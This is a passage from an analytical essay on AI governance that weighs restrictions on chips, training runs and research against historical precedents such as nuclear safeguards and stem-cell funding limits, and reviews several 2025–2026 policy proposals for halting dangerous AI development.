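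The policy slowed American research for a few years, and then the richest institutions got around it. The same could happen if a government limited public funding for AI research or regulated publicly funded computers. A limit on chips would be harder to escape. Donors can replace a government grant, but they cannot buy chips that nobody has made, though they can outbid other users for existing ones.

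Furman and colleagues acknowledge that counting citations to older papers cannot show researchers leaving for a completely new approach. One such approach appeared in 2006, when Shinya Yamanaka's laboratory in Kyoto turned ordinary mouse cells into cells much like embryonic ones. Human versions followed in 2007, and scientists could then do much of the same work without embryos. The restrictions may have made this discovery more attractive, but nobody can show that they made it happen sooner.

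When President Obama reversed the policy in March 2009, American research had already recovered, so there was little catching up left to do. The change also took effect slowly. Officials did not approve the first new cell lines until December 2009, and political and legal disputes kept future funding uncertain. This agrees with Heninger's expectation of no jump, but for a different reason, which is that people can catch up while a leaky restriction is still in force.

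### Bomb material and bomb design

Nuclear safeguards cover materials rather than research. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency account for the uranium and plutonium in civilian programmes, while much of the physics behind a bomb has been public for decades. In the 1960s an American weapons laboratory tested how much protection the remaining secrets gave.

The Nth Country Experiment began in 1964 at the laboratory in Livermore, California. Its managers hired physicists who had recently finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons, and allowed them to use only public information. When the physicists needed an experiment, they described it in writing, and weapons experts told them what the result would have been. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, the physicists had designed a plutonium bomb that the laboratory considered credible. One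 of them later said it would have had about the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

The physicists did not have to obtain any plutonium, which is the hard part of building a bomb. The Manhattan Project had spent nearly $1.9 billion by the end of 1945. About 84% of that went to the sites in Tennessee and Washington State that produced the uranium and plutonium, and about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bombs. The experiment tested only a design on paper, and a real programme would also need engineers, workshops and trials with explosives. But it suggested that a government trying to stop another country from getting nuclear weapons would gain far more from guarding the material than from guarding the idea.

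The record since then supports this, despite some bad failures. In 1963 Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. Alliances, cost and political pressure account for some of the difference, so safeguards don't explain all of it. India made its first bomb with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Pakistan relied on stolen designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, so the stolen knowledge that mattered most was how to produce the material, not how to build the bomb.

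A freeze can leave existing material available for later use, as happened in North Korea. Under a 1994 agreement with the United States, North Korea shut down its plutonium reactor and stored about 8,000 used fuel rods under inspection. When the deal broke down in 2002, North Korea expelled the inspectors and began extracting plutonium from the rods. It tested a bomb in October 2006. The agreement had held for eight years, during which North Korea could otherwise have made many more bombs. But the rods were still there when it ended, just as existing chips would remain after a halt to chip production.

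Controlling fissile material works because a bomb is impossible without it, very few facilities can produce it, and nobody has found a substitute. The other four restrictions each lacked at least one of these three conditions. Cruisers could do some of a battleship's work, private donors could replace federal money, underground tests could replace tests in the air, and extra warheads could replace extra missiles.

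### How far chips resemble fissile material

Chips meet the first two conditions fairly well. Nobody can train a leading model without a great many of them, and a handful of companies make them with machines that are even harder to copy than centrifuges. In some ways, chips are easier to control than nuclear material. Twenty-five kilograms of highly enriched uranium fits in a small box, while 100,000 H100s need about 110 megawatts of electricity. Plutonium lasts for thousands of years, but most chips fail or wear out within several years. A shortage of chips also slows AI research, whereas physicists can improve a bomb design on paper.

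The comparison is weakest on the third condition, because better algorithms can partly substitute for chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency has for decades treated eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. Better bomb designs need less, but not hundreds of times less. If algorithms improved threefold each year, after five years a training run would need about 240 times fewer chips. Inspectors would have to track ever smaller groups of chips, even if chip production stopped.

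Limiting plutonium limits the number of bombs, because each bomb needs its own. But people can copy a trained AI model freely, and controls on chips can do little to stop them. A single hidden project therefore matters more in AI than with bombs.

Civilian uses of chips are also harder to tell apart from dangerous ones than civilian uses of uranium are. Most power reactors burn uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, and bomb-makers usually want about 90%, so an inspector can tell fuel from weapons material by measuring its enrichment. An inspector cannot tell by measuring a chip whether it is used to recommend videos or to train a dangerous model. A company can also rent chips in another country and use them over the internet, as Chinese developers did under the export controls, which is impossible with plutonium.

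Fissile material is a good precedent for controlling a scarce physical input before the knowledge of how to use it, but not for leaving that knowledge unrestricted indefinitely. Safeguards have lasted because the amount of material needed for a bomb hardly changes. Better algorithms reduce the number of chips needed, so chip controls would last as long only if algorithmic progress became very slow.

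## Which restrictions can be put in place first

Stopping chips first may leave the smallest overhang, but a government can follow that order only if it can stop the chips. A single company can adopt some restrictions on its own, while others need a treaty. Rivals can also check some restrictions far more easily than others.

### Who can act, and how quickly

A company can pause its own training within a day. Anthropic needed nobody's permission to postpone its next pretraining run. Carlsmith says a company that is ahead can "burn a lead" by slowing down until its rivals catch up. It could also drop out of the race and accept falling behind, but neither choice stops anyone else from training.

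A country acting alone has the same problem. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that an American pause might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. If China joined but nobody enforced the rules elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

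A hardware halt needs several governments from the start, because the supply chain runs through only a few countries but each would have to agree. Taiwan matters most, since TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Taiwan's diplomatic position makes a treaty awkward. However, Taiwan already accepts international nuclear inspections under an arrangement with the United States, even though it is not a party to the nuclear non-proliferation treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest copying that arrangement.

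Any government could restrict research at home by passing a law, but the law would affect universities, publishing and private conversation. The United States did this with the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private citizen worked it out. In 1979 the government tried to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. It dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated freedom of speech, and the question is still open. Restricting AI research this way would be harder, because far more people do it and most of its uses are harmless.

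| Restriction | Who could impose it | How soon | How rivals could check | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | A company for itself, or a government for its companies | Days for a company, longer for a law or treaty | Find the large data centres and monitor what the chips do | Hidden chips, or training disguised as other work |
| Hardware halt | The few governments that control the supply chain | After negotiation | Watch factories by satellite and measure their electricity use | Chips made before the halt |
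| Research restriction | Each government at home | After legislation | Interview researchers, follow their employment and protect informants | Small teams, especially secret state ones |

Carlsmith doubts that the incentives to race are as bad as many people assume. They think governments would never agree to any of these restrictions, because each gains by racing whatever the other does. Suppose a government believes that the risk of extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too. But if it expects the rival to hold back, racing would raise the risk from 10% to 50%, so it might well prefer to hold back too. The problem is then mostly whether the governments can trust each other. The example works only if both believe numbers like these, and a leader who thinks the danger is imaginary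 would race anyway.

### What the technology already allows

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) lists 35 measures that governments could use and rates how ready the technology is for each. Fifteen have a high rating, which means that no technical obstacle remains. Twelve have a medium rating, which means that they need significant work before anyone could rely on them. Eight have a low rating, which means that nobody has a working prototype or that important details are still undefined. The table shows some of the measures that matter most for the order of restrictions.

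| What governments want to control | High | Medium | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip production | Shutting factories verifiably; watching for new ones | Controlling equipment and materials; inspecting working factories | Checking that new chips contain monitoring devices |
| Training | Setting compute limits; tracking chip shipments; inspecting data centres | Moving chips into declared data centres; setting capability limits | Monitoring through the chips themselves or through software |
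| Research | Tracking key researchers; instructing AI models not to do such research | Defining and banning dangerous research; monitoring researchers' work | None |

A hardware halt does best in the ratings. Its two essential tools are ready, and inspectors don't have to look inside data centres. A training cap is harder to enforce if owners keep using their chips, because someone has to distinguish forbidden training runs from ordinary work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that monitoring devices able to resist a capable state are two to five years away. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site, or owners would have to switch the chips off.

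No research measure has a low rating, because the ratings cover only technology and governments already know how to keep track of where a scientist lives and works. Whether a democracy should do that to thousands of people who have committed no crime is a separate and much harder question.

Barnett and colleagues then compare five plans for combining these measures, three of which had already been published. *A Narrow Path* would ban superintelligence for twenty years and license large training runs. *Keep the Future Human* relies on limits built into chips, along with strict liability for dangerous systems. *Superintelligence Strategy* would have states deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. The other two plans are new. One, called Last-minute Wake-up, assumes that leaders act only after serious harm. It begins with an emergency shutdown, followed by chip monitoring, bans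 on some research and perhaps limits on the use of existing models. All five plans require substantial control over compute, and most depend on tools with low ratings.

The remaining plan, the Chip Production Moratorium, would stop production of new AI chips worldwide. Barnett and colleagues argue that rival states could check this independently, because they would only need to confirm that a few dozen advanced factories are idle. As a last resort, one country might impose the moratorium alone, presumably by sabotage or force, since Barnett and colleagues mention how fragile chip factories are.

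They also write that controlling existing chips and restricting research would help, but "may not be necessary to delay dangerous AI by decades". That looks too optimistic. In the forum calculation using the AI Futures Model, stopping compute growth in 2027 delayed by nine years the arrival of AI that can replace a company's programmers, even after allowing for slower research. They also acknowledge that the plan depends on speed. In July 2025, they expected AI compute to grow tenfold in two years, so much of what the moratorium was meant to prevent now exists.

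### A draft agreement that restricts all three

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted an international agreement that would cover training, chips and research together. The United States and China would lead it, and a technical agency would run the inspections. The agreement's limits on training depend on the number of operations.

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
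| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors must approve it, and it may use only methods on an approved list |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The limit on training compute is low. Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much, and Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 existing models above the limit in mid-2025. People could keep using those models. The agency could also allow larger runs for purposes it considers safe, such as self-driving cars or medicine.

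The proposal treats existing chips more strictly than most others do. Within 120 days, each country would have to move every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents into a declared and monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few private individuals. Owners would keep their chips and could use them remotely. On fairly optimistic assumptions, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster of that size could not easily break the ban.

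Finding all these clusters would be hard. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably locate sites with 10,000 chips, are unsure about 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. They reject tracking only new chips and letting the old ones become a shrinking share of the total, because a secret project needs a certain number of chips regardless of how many others exist.

Chip production would continue except at factories whose output inspectors could not track, though the two leading governments could also cap the number of chips made each year. This is much milder than a hardware halt and leaves a large compute overhang. With 100,000 H100s, a country that broke the agreement could pass the 10²⁴ limit in about eight hours. If the world had dismantled its chips and factories, the same country might need a decade. Scher and colleagues recognise the danger but think inspections,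 backed by force, make it acceptable, and they want people to keep the benefits of existing AI.

The research limits cover better training methods for general-purpose AI, methods for training across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips and better ways of making them. Each government would ban the most dangerous work and monitor the rest. Inspectors would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations. They would also look for unfamiliar methods in the training runs they approve, since a new method would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues count around 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies and about 70,000 people attending the top AI conferences.

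There are three arguments for restricting research from the beginning. First, methods improve steadily. If they become three times more efficient each year, the 16-chip limit would have to fall to about two chips after two years to give the same protection. Second, progress can come in jumps. By one estimate, the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress, and a similar jump could come without warning. Third, a completely different approach to AI might need so few chips that monitoring them would achieve little.

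*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) takes the less demanding view that strict control of even one part of AI development can be useful. The two positions are compatible if their aims differ. Controlling one part can gain time, while Scher and colleagues want a halt that could last for decades.

They also sketch how governments might get there. The United States and China would begin by tracking chips, opening secure lines of communication and telling each other about large training runs. Binding limits on training, chips and research would come later in one package, so the path is gradual but doesn't restrict one input before another.

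### Power, enforcement and safety research

Carlsmith supports efforts to restrain AI, but worries most that these efforts could concentrate power. Within one country, a regulator can approve or forbid new models without owning any, as an aviation regulator certifies aircraft without building them. No neutral regulator exists above the great powers, so the strongest states would probably enforce the rules themselves and might end up controlling the technology too. The draft agreement's governing council has only two members at first.

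Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the monitoring. They reply that without an agreement, a company might build a superintelligence it could control, giving one to ten people unmatched power. This is a strong answer for people who expect superintelligence soon, but those who think it is far off would get very little in return for accepting the surveillance.

A restriction may also give authoritarian countries time to catch up with democracies, as Carlsmith points out, and Scher and colleagues list the loss of America's technological lead among the downsides of their plan.

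Enforcement looks weakest against China and the United States, where it matters most. Under the draft, inspectors can visit a suspected site at short notice only if the whole council agrees, so either country could block an inspection on its own territory. Each would still have its own spies and satellites, and the draft allows sabotage, seizure of chips and military strikes as a last resort. But two nuclear powers would be reluctant to bomb each other's data centres based on disputed intelligence.

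Secret research makes limits on compute harder to sustain. Carlsmith calculates that if the compute needed for a given capability halves every eight months, a project with a tenth of a paused leader's compute would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, but governments that could not rule out such a project might start their own as insurance. The race would then continue in algorithms alone. Carlsmith still thinks that limits on compute could hold for at least a few years, but doubts that they could hold for decades.

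If the time is limited, people have to use it well, so Carlsmith wants any restriction to leave room for AI safety research, including research done by AI systems. The draft leaves some room, because researchers could study existing models and train them a little further. Scher and colleagues are much more doubtful about handing the problem to AI. They argue that early systems might be too weak to solve it, and that systems strong enough might not be trustworthy.

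Moving forward again would be even harder. Before approving a stronger model, an international body would have to examine how the developer made it, and Carlsmith expects governments to assume that anything they show such a body will reach their rivals. The draft's approved list avoids some of this problem, since a run that uses only familiar methods would reveal few secrets, but the problem would return when a country wanted approval for a new method.

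### The options that disappear first

Barnett's *The Closing Window* describes fifteen ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI before they decide to use that ability, and assesses how hard each would be to reverse. The table lists those most relevant to the order of restrictions.

| Development | Reversing it would be |
|---|---|
| Better algorithms | Almost impossible |
| New approaches that need far less compute | Almost impossible |
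| A finished model that is catastrophically dangerous, or could help build one | Almost impossible |
| Existing chips spread too widely to track | Difficult |
| Chip production spreads to many more places | Difficult |
| Limits on research fail | Difficult |
| Owners learn to defeat chip monitoring | Possible |
| States refuse international inspections | Possible |

The argument for restricting hardware early is that chips are much harder to find after they are sold. Barnett thinks new chips are considerably easier to track than those already in use, because so few factories make them. The stock of chips grows so fast that if tracking had begun a year ago, inspectors would now have records for most of it.

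Governments could start without stopping any production. Barnett suggests requiring new chips to report their location, encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips, and keeping chip-making machines out of countries unlikely to accept inspections. None of these steps reduces the overhang, but they keep a hardware halt or a training cap possible at a small cost.

The same table shows a problem with restricting hardware first. If governments stop chip production but leave research unrestricted for a few years, whatever researchers discover in that time can't be undone. A short gap might do little harm, because halting chip production would also slow research, but a long one could leave governments trying to control clusters too small to find.

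Research limits may also work only for a while. Barnett expects interviews and other measures aimed at human researchers to become far less effective once AI can automate their research.

Leaving training until last carries a similar risk. A finished model needs only a few chips to run, and nobody knows how to prove to a rival that every copy has been deleted. If a company trained a model that could do AI research while governments were still negotiating over chips and algorithms, those governments would have to monitor how people use even small clusters. Barnett therefore wants governments to restrict training before such a model exists, and warns that they may not recognise when it becomes too late.

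Barnett writes in his 2026 paper that governments would probably need some research limits to restrain AI for more than a few months. That is hard to reconcile with the 2025 suggestion that a chip moratorium alone might gain decades. Unlike the earlier plan, the later one lets chip production continue, which leaves more hardware for each new method. Even so, the case for postponing research limits has much less support in the later paper.

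A complete restriction on research is probably unrealistic at the start. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments begin by limiting publication and funding. Those limits would slow the spread of new methods to small groups and foreign competitors. They would do much less to slow the leading companies, which pay for their own research and already keep many of their best methods secret.
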